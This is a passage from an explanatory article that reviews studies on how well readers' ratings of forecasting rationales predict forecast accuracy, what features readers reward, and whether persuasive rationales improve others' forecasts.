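Even so, disagreement between raters explains very little of the weak correlation, because each rationale had about 11 ratings and the analysis used their average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average, meaning the share of its variation that would reappear with a new set of raters. For k raters whose ratings correlate at r with one another:

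reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 11.2 and r = 0.33, the reliability is about 0.85. Dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability, 0.92, gives an estimate of what the correlation would have been with perfectly reliable ratings. This raises it only slightly, from 0.07 to about 0.08.

This correction is calculated from Karvetski and colleagues' figures, but they did not publish it. It assumes that the 850 pairs are typical of all the raters, that every rationale had the average number of ratings, and that raters' errors are independent. The first two assumptions barely affect the result. Even if every rationale had only three ratings, the minimum for inclusion, the corrected correlation would be only 0.09.

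The third assumption matters more because averaging cancels errors that differ from one reader to the next but preserves any mistake that most readers share. If nearly everyone overrates polished prose, the average of 11 readers will overrate it too, and their agreement will count as good measurement in the formula. The correction therefore shows only that adding more readers of the same kind would barely have improved the prediction.

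Disagreement is a bigger problem for someone reading alone. Under the same assumptions, one ACE reader's ratings would have correlated at about 0.04 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

### Why averaging over an author's rationales helps

The ACE correlation for forecasters rose from 0.26 to 0.40 as the researchers raised the minimum number of rated rationales per person from one to ten. Reduced noise can explain much of this increase. Someone with ten rated rationales has answered at least ten questions, so luck has had more chance to average out in their season score. Their average rating is also a better guide to how they usually write, since one unusually careful or careless paragraph affects it less. But the samples contain different mixtures of people, and the smallest has only 141, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

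The larger jump, from 0.07 for single forecasts to 0.40 for forecasters, is a 5.7-fold difference in how well ratings predicted accuracy. The difference for past accuracy was similar, at 5.4-fold. The match is only rough because the samples and season scores differ, but noise in the outcomes would produce something like it.

In the Team Dynamics study, averaging over each person's work raised the correlation only from 0.19 to 0.33. One possible reason is that numerical questions leave less luck in each score, so averaging has less to remove. Readers may also have noticed strengths and weaknesses of particular forecasts, which averaging would hide. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

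Noise is probably not the only reason the correlation is higher for forecasters than for single forecasts. Ratings may also reflect how much effort a person generally puts into forecasting. The evidence is that readers tend to rate longer rationales higher, and that length (measured as the square root of the word count) had a correlation of 0.24 with forecaster-level accuracy across the main ACE sample, but between -0.01 and 0.01 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

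If luck alone explained the difference between single forecasts and season scores, the correlation for single forecasts should have been about 0.04, based on the ratio for past accuracy. A correlation that size would have been easy to detect in 55,463 forecasts. So people who write more seem to do better over a season for reasons that don't show in the accuracy of the forecast they are explaining. One likely reason is that they return to their questions and update their forecasts, which counts only toward the season score.

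The contrast was less sharp in the season-to-season comparison, where length had correlations of 0.30 and 0.03. Good forecasters may also write most when they are least sure, which could hide a benefit of length within each person's work. But if diligence accounts for part of the 0.40, a high average rating partly reflects how hard a forecaster works, and only part of the figure can reflect how well readers judge arguments.

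### Ratings given after the outcome

All of these comparisons require readers who don't yet know what happened. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people judge the same decision differently once they know its result. For example, people rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly if they were told the patient recovered than if they were told the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Replications found the same effect, which psychologists call outcome bias.

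Outcome bias would make readers seem better at spotting accurate forecasts than they are. Suppose readers cannot tell apart the rationales from the earlier group of forecasters like A and B, so their ratings are random. If they then learned the outcomes and raised their rating by half a standard deviation whenever a forecast beat the crowd, the correlation between ratings and single-forecast accuracy would be about 0.22, three times the ACE figure.

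Both data sets avoid this problem because readers gave their ratings while they could still revise their own forecasts. Someone looking back at old forecasts is still exposed to it. If the event in the first example did not happen, B's doubts would seem perceptive and A's confidence careless, and a reader would find it hard to remember that A had the better forecast.

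## Do rationales that change readers' minds improve their forecasts?

On the evidence so far, rationales that change readers' minds improve their forecasts only very slightly. Schwartz and colleagues tracked what forecasters did after reading other people's anonymous tips. The tips that changed the most minds were barely more likely than other tips to move readers in the right direction, and a high rating made no measurable difference. Later experiments in which people exchanged rationales haven't shown a reliable gain in accuracy.

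### Ratings, influence and benefit

Schwartz and colleagues found these correlations between the tips' ratings, their influence (how often readers revised) and their benefit (how often those revisions improved accuracy):

| | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and influence | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Influence and benefit | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Ratings and benefit | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

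The intervals are a standard calculation from the number of tips and are somewhat too narrow, because many tips dealt with the same questions.

Tips that readers rated highly tended to influence them more. Ratings explain about 20% of the variation in influence, but far less of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts. The link between ratings and influence is not stronger partly because a reader can find a tip useful and still have no reason to revise their forecast. For example, one tip's writer predicted that a group of foreign ministers would meet and merely express hope for a summit, citing the cautious language in a Chinese news report. A reader who expected a summit might have lowered their forecast sharply, while someone who already thought a summit unlikely might have rated the tip just as highly and changed nothing.

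A tip's influence accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in how much readers gained from revising their forecasts, and its ratings account for almost none. Tips that persuaded many readers were almost as likely to mislead the readers they persuaded as tips that persuaded few.

The revisions may still have been useful on average. Suppose that 80% of the revisions after every tip were improvements. A tip's influence would then be uncorrelated with how often the revisions after it were improvements, but the tips that moved the most readers would have produced the most improvements. Schwartz and colleagues don't report what share of all revisions were improvements. Their correlations show only that a tip's persuasiveness was a poor predictor of whether its readers were right to follow it.

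Some of the revisions may also have been unrelated to the tips. Forecasters often revise because of the news, and these forecasters were working at their own computers, where they could look things up. The researchers put the revision link beside each tip to limit this, but they didn't compare the revisions with those of similar forecasters who had seen no tip, so we don't know how many readers would have changed their forecasts anyway.

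These results probably come from the same exercise as the ACE ratings that Karvetski and colleagues analysed. IARPA funded the research, and the tip about the foreign ministers cites an article from March 2015, during the tournament's fourth and last season. Both papers describe anonymous tips that readers on another platform rated from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the writer's forecast and 0.01 with the benefit to readers. Since both correlations seem to come from one set of ratings, they don't rule out that another group of raters might have done better.

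### How much could the measure of benefit detect?

Benefit is a noisy measure, so even good judgments of tips would have correlated only weakly with it. Many tips had only one revision, which makes their benefit either 0% or 100%. Luck in the outcome adds more noise. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a tip persuades a reader to move from 50% to 70%. This is the best possible revision, and it lowers the reader's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. But there is a 30% chance that the event doesn't happen and the revision counts as harmful.

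Having more readers wouldn't remove this luck, because everyone who reads a tip is forecasting the same event. If ten readers raise their probabilities after reading it and the event doesn't happen, all ten revisions count as harmful because of one unlucky outcome.

The measure can also count a bad revision as an improvement. Schwartz and colleagues recorded only whether accuracy rose or fell, which on a yes-or-no question depends on whether readers moved towards the outcome, not on whether they moved by a sensible amount. If an event has a true chance of 4% and a reader lowers her forecast from 5% to 1%, her error grows from one percentage point to three. There is still a 96% chance that the event won't happen and her revision will count as an improvement.

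Despite this noise, the tips' wording did predict benefit somewhat. Schwartz and colleagues trained a statistical model on short word sequences, parts of speech and categories of noun, then tested it on unseen tips. For benefit, they used a random sample of 500 tips with more than three revisions each, because these tips' scores were more reliable. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with benefit. Tip length, their baseline, had a correlation of only 0.02 with benefit but 0.24 with influence, so longer tips tended to change more minds but were hardly more beneficial.

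The model's correlation of 0.21 isn't directly comparable to the ratings' 0.01, because the model was tested on tips whose benefit was measured more precisely. But averaging over k revisions can multiply a correlation by at most the square root of k. If the ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with the benefit of tips with one revision each, the correlation would be at most 0.03 for tips with nine. The real increase would be smaller, because some tips in the full set already had several revisions and revisions of the same forecast share the same luck. So noise probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the readers and the model.

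The model may not have detected good reasoning, though. Tips that led to improvements used more words such as "no" and "unlikely". If most of the events in these questions didn't happen, as is common in forecasting tournaments, a tip that argued against an event would usually have moved readers towards the correct answer, even if its argument was weak. The researchers also chose the 500 test tips at random from all the questions, so the model could have learned from other tips about the same events. They reduced this problem by using only features that appeared in at least half of the questions, which excludes most names and places but not words like "unlikely".

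Even if the model had learned only that predictions of no change are usually right, as this sceptical interpretation holds, readers could have gained more from the tips than their ratings suggest. Readers who gave more weight to tips predicting no change would have improved their forecasts more often.

### Exchanging rationales in Delphi groups

Researchers who study the Delphi method have asked more directly when people revise towards the truth. In a Delphi study, an organiser collects anonymous judgments from a panel, often with reasons, and shares them with the other members. Everyone can then revise their answers, and the organiser may repeat the process until the answers settle. The method is supposed to let people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most dominant or dogmatic.

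Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, give the name "virtuous opinion change" to a revision that makes a judgment more accurate. They argue that a panel improves only if its less accurate members move towards its more accurate ones more than the other way round. For yes-or-no answers, this condition can be written as a formula. If c is the share of people who start with the right answer, w the share of wrong people who switch, and b the share of right people who switch, then:

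change in the share of right answers = (1 − c)w − cb

If half the panel starts out right, the panel improves when the people who are wrong are more likely to switch than the people who are right. If 70% start out right, fewer people are left to correct, so those who are wrong must be more than 2.3 times as likely to switch, and at 80%, more than four times as likely. Rationales that persuade everyone equally would therefore make a panel worse if most of its members started out right.

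To test what makes people change their forecasts, Bolger and colleagues ran an experiment with 252 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each participant answered ten short-term yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. They also wrote a rationale and gave their confidence, from 50% to 100%. Then they saw between 6 and 18 answers with rationales, which the researchers had prepared from the responses of 30 other people, and could revise their own. Two-thirds of the answers they saw disagreed with theirs, whichever answer they had chosen.

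Very few people changed their minds. Even in the conditions with the most changes, participants switched only slightly more than one answer in ten. The researchers connect this to earlier studies in which people gave their own opinions more weight than their advisers'. The researchers considered many of the rationales in their study quite persuasive, more so than some that real Delphi panels produce.

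When participants did switch answers, they went from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Bolger and colleagues scored the first kind of switch as +1 and the second as −1, then totaled each person's scores over the ten questions. Nothing they measured predicted this total. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking switched more often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly more than other people's. On one question, switches to the wrong answer greatly outnumbered switches to the right one, even though participants had seen reasons for both answers. The researchers conclude that more persuasive arguments don't necessarily lead to more accurate forecasts.

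These results contain one sign that readers had some judgment. Most participants started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, and they were evenly split on the other two. If those who were right and those who were wrong had been equally easy to persuade, switches to the wrong answer should have been more common overall. But on most questions, switches to the right answer were more common, so the people who were wrong must have switched more readily. The size of the opposing majority can't explain this, because it was two to one for everyone. Lower confidence is also unlikely to explain it, since initial confidence didn't predict switching.

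The pattern of switches suggests that the rationales for the right answer may have been somewhat more convincing, but Bolger and colleagues did not test this. With so few switches on each question, some of the pattern could be chance.

Some of the switches may not have been responses to arguments. People changed their answers least often when they saw nine others, and more often when they saw six, or twelve or more. Bolger and colleagues suggest that participants may have weighed the arguments when there were only a few, and followed the majority when there were too many to read carefully. This is speculation, because they had no direct evidence of how people read the rationales. But if they are right, a longer list of rationales could change more minds because of the number of people on one side, even if nobody found the reasons better.

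The experiment also left little room for smaller improvements. A participant who read a good counterargument and went from 90% sure to 60% sure would have become much better calibrated if the original answer was wrong, but would count as not having changed. Numerical forecasts let people revise their answers partially. Bolger and colleagues note that combining one's own estimate with other people's is often the best strategy for someone who can't tell who knows more, and that a yes-or-no choice rules this out. They also say that opinions usually change substantially between rounds in practical Delphi surveys, most of which use finer scales. Their results are weak evidence about what experts would do in such a survey.

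People are more willing to follow advice when it comes with reasons. Bolger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which advisers' reasons had a large effect on whether people accepted their advice. Written reasons were more persuasive in that study than reasons given face to face. But the study doesn't show that people were right to follow the advice.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

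Participants in the experiments so far spent little time on each rationale and had no chance to reply. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 participants from June to October 2022 to argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it, as well as the Team Dynamics study. Some participants were specialists in threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. The others were superforecasters, who had proven records on short-term questions but usually no special knowledge of these subjects.

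The organisers wanted participants' rationales to improve other people's forecasts, not only to change them. The tournament's recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

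The specialists put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. They disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. This was true even of the most active participants, so a failure to read one another's arguments doesn't fully explain the lack of persuasion.

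Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise report that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who weighed each new piece of evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long-term risk.

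This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous in a few decades should also make extreme long-term forecasts and ordinary short-term ones. Many participants may also have known the main arguments before the tournament began. If they had already taken an argument into account, they had no reason to revise their forecasts after reading it again, even if it was a good one.

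By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. According to the institute's summary of that report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

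Neither group was consistently more accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. For example, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. A superforecaster who had adopted the specialists' figure would have improved their Brier score from about 0.95 to 0.84. On green technology, the specialists would have improved their forecasts by moving towards the superforecasters' view. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50.

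Combining everyone's forecasts worked better than relying on either group. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Even after their discussions, individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. There is weak evidence that the median forecast did somewhat better than the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

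The median's success suggests that readers' forecasts could improve after an exchange of rationales simply because the readers move towards each other's forecasts. If two people's errors are independent and about equally large, the average of their forecasts has half the expected squared error of either forecast alone. A reader who moves halfway towards a stranger's forecast can therefore expect to become more accurate even if the stranger's rationale is no better than their own. An improvement would show that readers recognised the better arguments only if it were larger than what they would have gained by moving towards the other forecasts without reading the reasons.

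The institute's summary compares the participants with one another, with members of the public and with the simple formulas. It doesn't compare their forecasts before and after they read one another's rationales, so it can't show whether the few who were persuaded became more accurate. The near-term results also don't show which side should have changed its mind about the long-term risks, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about the dangers facing humanity by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030, but most of the remaining disagreement is about outcomes much further away.

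## What do readers reward in a rationale?

Readers mostly reward length and facts. In the ACE data, a rationale's length correlated at 0.62 with its average rating, but at −0.03 with the accuracy of its forecast. Extreme confidence predicted less accurate forecasts more strongly than any other feature did, but it hardly affected ratings. Readers could broadly tell good features from bad ones, but they misjudged how much each one mattered.

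### The features that win ratings

To find out what readers respond to, Karvetski and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o check each rationale for sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. The model scored each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if it was clearly present. For example, a rationale is "Fact Based" if it consists mostly of statements with details, data or sources that someone could check. The opposite is "FOG Based", where FOG stands for "fact-deficient, obfuscating generalities".

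Fact-based writing had a correlation of 0.64 with the average rating, slightly higher than the 0.62 for length. Length is again measured as the square root of the word count, so going from 25 words to 100 is the same increase as going from 100 to 225. The plain word count had a correlation of only 0.48, which suggests that each extra word adds less to a rating than the one before.

They then predicted ratings from all the features together, using a type of regression (LASSO) that drops features that add little. The predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ratings, so ratings are much easier to predict from a text than accuracy is. These were the largest weights in each direction:

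| Feature | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +0.179 |
| Fact-based writing | +0.133 |
| Easily found news or data | +0.083 |
| Concrete reasoning | +0.035 |
| Vague generalities | −0.025 |

Of the 14 features that remained, only two lowered ratings, and only slightly. Readers seem to have rewarded what a rationale contained and rarely penalized its faults. Rationales that relied on gut feeling, oversimplified or used only confirming evidence tended to get lower ratings, but these faults didn't help predict ratings once the regression included length, facts and the other remaining features.

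### Right directions, wrong weights

Karvetski and colleagues compared how each feature correlated with ratings and with the accuracy of single forecasts. Across the features, the two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.45. For example, concrete reasoning and attention to timing went with higher ratings and better accuracy, while vagueness and oversimplification went with lower ratings and worse accuracy.

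Such comparisons can flatter readers, because good features tend to occur together. Suppose that accuracy depends only on avoiding oversimplification, that readers care only about facts, and that these two qualities have a correlation of 0.5. Without any noise, the results would be:

| | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with accuracy | Weight in ratings | Weight in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
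| Facts | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding oversimplification | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These readers reward a rationale for being factual but ignore whether it is simplistic, which is the only one of the two qualities that matters. A factual but simplistic rationale would therefore fool them. They appear to value both qualities because all four correlations are positive.

To separate the features, Karvetski and colleagues used the same fifty patterns and length to predict ratings in one regression and accuracy in another. On a common scale, the two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.06. Length had the largest weight for ratings but a small negative one for accuracy. Fact-based writing had a large weight for ratings and a small one for accuracy. When two rationales are alike in length and every other pattern, the more factual one has hardly any advantage in accuracy, though facts may still be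 useful to a forecaster.

A rationale counted as extremely confident if it said an event "will" or "will not" happen, or called the outcome nearly certain. Extreme confidence had the largest weight of any feature in the accuracy regression, and that weight was negative, but its weight for ratings was close to zero.

The correlation of 0.06 is imprecise. Luck in the outcomes makes the accuracy weights noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Weight can also split oddly between overlapping features. In the main ACE sample, for example, extreme confidence had a negative weight, while describing an outcome as inevitable or impossible had a positive one, although both express great certainty. Some of the mismatch also arose because readers couldn't see the probabilities, and whether a rationale fitted its probability was one of the best signs of accuracy in that sample.

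The published correlations do allow an estimate of how much the preference for length costs. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives the link between ratings and accuracy among rationales of equal length:

(0.07 − 0.62 × (−0.03)) / √((1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.03²)) ≈ 0.11

Correcting for length would therefore raise the correlation between ratings and single-forecast accuracy from 0.07 to about 0.11. That gain is useful, but the corrected correlation would still be only about half the 0.23 for the language model's scores of the same rationales.

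### Two invented rationales

Suppose the question is whether a country's parliament will pass a pension bill by 30 June. Forecaster A gives 97% and writes:

> The government holds 81 of the 150 seats. The finance committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 9 on 3 April, and Reuters reports that the final vote is on 12 June. The prime minister calls the reform her top priority, and the country must pass it to receive a €2 billion loan instalment in July. The two largest unions ended their strike in March. The opposition cannot stop the bill, so it will pass.

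Forecaster B gives 65% and writes:

> Governments here have passed about six in ten of their major bills on schedule. This one has a majority, so I'd put its chances slightly higher, but a delay is quite possible.

B starts from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. If A continued in the same style for another two paragraphs, it would be one standard deviation above average in length, facts and easily found news. If B is one standard deviation below average in all three, and both rationales are otherwise average, the rating regression predicts about 3.2 for A and 2.4 for B. Claiming that the bill will pass does not lower A's predicted rating. The base rate barely raises B's, because the pattern that covers such uses of past data adds only 0.02 per standard deviation.

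If the true chance is 70%, the Brier scores are:

| | Bill passes | Bill does not pass | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (97%) | 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.283 |
| B (65%) | 0.123 | 0.423 | 0.213 |

B has the better forecast, although A will score better seven times out of ten. The facts in A's rationale may all be correct, but they don't justify near certainty. A would score better on average only if the true chance were above 81%.

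B's advantage here comes from avoiding false certainty rather than from citing the base rate. In the main ACE sample, statistical reasoning had almost no weight in predicting the accuracy of single forecasts once the other patterns were included. Speculation about what "could" or "might" happen had a negative weight, so vague hedging doesn't fix overconfidence either.

### The same preferences in other analyses

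Readers in the Team Dynamics study also preferred long, factual rationales. Length was the strongest predictor of their helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.53, followed by fact-based writing at 0.43. When Karvetski and colleagues applied their model of the ACE ratings to these rationales, its predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with the helpfulness ratings, barely better than length alone. A preference for length may therefore be most of what the two groups had in common.

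Even so, Team Dynamics ratings better predicted the accuracy of single forecasts. The researchers don't report whether length correlated with accuracy in that study, so the preference for length may have done less harm there.

Schwartz and colleagues analysed the wording of ACE tips directly. Length alone predicted ratings with a correlation of 0.59, and adding a standard measure of reading difficulty brought no significant improvement. To see what else mattered, they tested each word and part of speech while holding length constant. These parts of speech and layout features stood out:

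| Measure | Features that went with higher scores |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Parentheses, numbers, line breaks, quotation marks, past-tense verbs |
| Influence | The same five |
| Benefit | Adverbs, subordinating conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas" |

Highly rated tips also used words such as "news" and "article", and linked to Reuters. Most of these features suggest that the writer has looked something up. Readers rated tips with these features highly and revised their forecasts in response, but the revisions were no more likely to be improvements. Tips that mentioned dates, for instance, were better at changing readers' forecasts than at improving them. Tips about oil prices and production got higher ratings than their influence would suggest.

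Schwartz and colleagues interpret subordinating conjunctions as a sign of flexible thinking, because writers use them to relate ideas. This is plausible, but the grammatical categories may be too broad to support it. The tags commonly used with their software group subordinating conjunctions with prepositions such as "of", and treat "not" as an adverb. If the researchers used those tags, the result for adverbs may partly repeat their finding that tips with words like "no" and "unlikely" led to better revisions.

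### Noticing when a forecast doesn't fit its reasons

A reader who can see the forecast can check whether it follows from the reasons. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) turned this check into a rule in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*. A forecaster agrees or disagrees with arguments for and against an event, and a formula converts these votes into a strength between 0 and 1 for the claim that the event will happen. A coherent forecast must be above a chosen starting probability if the strength is above 0.5, below that probability if the strength is below 0.5, and close to it if the strength is exactly 0.5.

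Suppose Alex accepts one argument against a tennis player's chances and rejects one argument in the player's favour. The rule treats the rejected argument as a second argument against, and each argument has a strength of 0.5. Their combined strength is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 0.75, which reduces the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. Alex's forecast is then coherent only if it is below the starting probability of 50%.

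The researchers tried the rule on 169 visitors to a London festival in June 2024. They took starting probabilities from a betting exchange and the forecasting site Metaculus, then compared the visitors' average forecasts with those same figures:

| Question | Outside forecast | All visitors | Coherent visitors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| England wins Euro 2024 | 20% | 38% (83 people) | 35% (27 people) |
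| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 61% (54 people) | 63% (6 people) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 60% (38 people) | 77% (6 people) |

Removing incoherent forecasts moved all three averages closer to the outside forecast. But two of the filtered averages come from only six people, and the comparison is with another forecast, not with actual outcomes. When the starting probability was 50% for every question, the England average moved slightly away from the outside forecast.

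A larger test used 2,923 possible answers to questions from the public site Good Judgment Open. Four language models gave a forecast for each answer and generated one argument for it and one against. Overall, 69% to 77% of the models' forecasts were right, compared with 78% to 82% of the coherent ones, which implies that about 53% to 73% of the incoherent ones were right. But keeping only the coherent forecasts meant discarding 41% to 56% of each model's forecasts, and those that remained may have been on easier questions.

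Gorur and colleagues then tested whether people apply the rule without being told to. They recruited 100 participants on Prolific and kept the 46 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw four short debates about an invented tennis match or election, with Alex's votes on the arguments and a randomly assigned forecast below, at or above 50%. Participants said whether they agreed with the forecast.

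Participants accepted 44 of the 56 coherent forecasts (79%) and 76 of the 128 incoherent ones (59%). Their answers matched the rule 52% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance given how often each participant accepted a forecast. So they noticed incoherence to some extent but still accepted most incoherent forecasts.

This may not always have been a mistake, because the participants had to say whether they agreed with a forecast, not whether it followed from Alex's votes. A third of the forecasts were exactly 50%, which someone following the rule would reject whenever the votes leaned either way. But someone who knew nothing about the two players could reasonably accept 50%.

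The researchers expected people to follow the rule more closely in simple debates, but found the opposite. They suggest that complex debates make people think harder. However, their table appears to give variances instead of standard deviations. With the correct values, the three one-sided p-values rise from between .002 and .04 to between about .07 and .19, so chance could explain the differences.

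### Is length a fair sign of thoroughness?

Readers have good reasons to give some credit for length. Schwartz and colleagues point out that forecasters had no strong incentive to write long tips, so a long one probably reflects thorough work. Readers using the ACE rating scale were also asked to reward ten techniques, and using more of them takes more words. Forecasters who write longer rationales also tend to be more accurate over a season.

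But length hardly helps a reader choose between two forecasts or decide which of two tips to act on. The checklist can't fully explain the preference for length, because Team Dynamics readers had no such checklist and still preferred longer rationales. Length might be more informative if the comparison included rationales of fewer than ten words, which both data sets leave out.

An experiment within ACE shows that longer and more factual rationales do not always come with better forecasts. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course on probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones over three seasons. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. Their rationales also contained more facts, statistical reasoning and easily found news, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

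Most of these features earn higher ratings, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. Average normalised scores were −0.12 with training and −0.13 without. In the first of the three seasons, the trained group did better by about a third of a standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .15) and nearly disappeared in the other two. Training may still have a modest benefit, since a rough 95% interval for the overall effect runs from −0.18 to +0.20 standard deviations.

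## Does the text hold signs of accuracy that readers miss?

Rationales contain some signs of accuracy that readers miss, but these signs are modest and more useful for identifying poor forecasts than the best ones. A language model's scores for ACE rationales predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than readers' ratings did, but this may be partly because the model was given each forecaster's probability and the readers were not. On newer questions, whose outcomes the model could not have learned in training, readers' ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the model's scores did.

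### Earlier searches

Researchers began by measuring vocabulary and style. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, took 55,099 forecasts with written justifications from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and ranked the 2,284 people who made them by standardised Brier score. The 500 best forecasters wrote longer justifications than the 500 worst. They also used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, kept a more neutral tone, and referred more to the past and less to the present and future. Their writing also contained more sentences that a program labelled as uncertain rather than certain.

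The researchers then trained classifiers to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their writing. The best classifier correctly classified 77% of people when it had to separate only the top 200 from the bottom 200. With the top and bottom 1,000, which is nearly everyone, it classified 65% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder test, a classifier saw only the first justification each person wrote. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, 67 belonged to the better half of forecasters. When people were ranked instead by the Brier score of their first forecast, which can't be calculated until the question resolves, 62 of the top 100 did. The difference could be chance, but a person's first justification seems to indicate their skill at least as well as the score of their first forecast.

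Zong and colleagues also studied individual forecasts, using 16,044 notes in which 19 stock analysts predicted companies' earnings per share. They compared each error with the analyst's own average so that better analysts' notes had no advantage. Their best classifier correctly labeled forecasts as accurate or inaccurate 64% to 71% of the time. This time, the accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements, not more. The researchers suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that any one person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. Analysts who hedged more tended to have smaller errors, but the rank correlation was only −0.24, which could easily be due to chance with 19 analysts.

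A simpler explanation is that analysts hedge when a company is hard to forecast. The researchers tested their classifiers on companies and years kept out of the training data, which stops a classifier from memorising names but doesn't control for how predictable each company is. They also divided each error by the company's actual earnings, which inflates errors when earnings are close to zero. One analyst's estimate of $1.63 for a company that lost a cent per share counted as an error of 16,400%. Inaccurate notes also contained more negative words, as one would expect if the classifiers were partly detecting companies in trouble.

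Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues expected from theory that good forecasters would use comparison classes and weigh conflicting arguments (*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, published in 2022 under another title). For example, one question in a 2019 tournament was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which gives a starting point for a probability.

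They trained a classifier on 200 rationales, half of which used a comparison class, to recognise the vocabulary of such comparisons. An existing program scored "dialectical complexity", which is high when a text sets competing views against each other ("however") and low when it takes one view. The researchers averaged these scores over each person's rationales and compared them with forecaster-level accuracy in two IARPA tournaments:

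| | 2019 tournament (485 people) | ACE (1,948 forecaster-seasons) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Tentative wording, which resembles the hedging that Zong and colleagues found in good forecasters, hardly predicted accuracy in ACE. The other two measures predicted accuracy in both tournaments, and did so better than length, although both rose steeply with length. The classifier also predicted accuracy better than forecasters' own reports. In ACE's last season, forecasters could tick a box to report considering a comparison class. Ticking the box had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the classifier.

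The ACE correlations pool people who worked alone with superforecasters who worked in elite teams. In the last season, superforecasters averaged 83 words per rationale, and untrained people who worked alone averaged 28. Superforecasters were also more accurate, by nearly half a standard deviation. Any feature that distinguishes a superforecaster's writing from an untrained person's will therefore correlate with accuracy, even if it has nothing to do with good reasoning.

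None of these measures captures how the parts of an argument fit together. In *FORECAST2023*, Górska, Lawrence and Reed (2024) had eleven trained analysts map 205 rationales from the 2019 tournament by hand, splitting them into separate claims and marking which claims supported, contradicted or restated others. When different analysts redid 15 of the 120 maps, the two versions agreed well (kappa of 0.78). Supporting links outnumbered conflicting ones by 968 to 74, so forecasters seldom wrote down the case against their own view.

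Górska and colleagues left the link between argument structure and accuracy for later work, and their collection may be too small to show one. If a feature of the maps had a true correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, a sample of 120 would give a statistically significant result only slightly more than half the time.

### How the markers become one score

Language models can look for things that are hard to detect from vocabulary, such as whether a forecaster oversimplifies. This is the idea behind the Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) of Karvetski and colleagues, who took their sixty patterns from forecasting courses, earlier studies of rationales and the psychology of judgment. Each pattern has a name, a short description and a prediction about how it relates to accuracy. These are five of them:

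| Pattern | What the model looks for | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reasoning | Past data, a base rate or a simple model | Positive |
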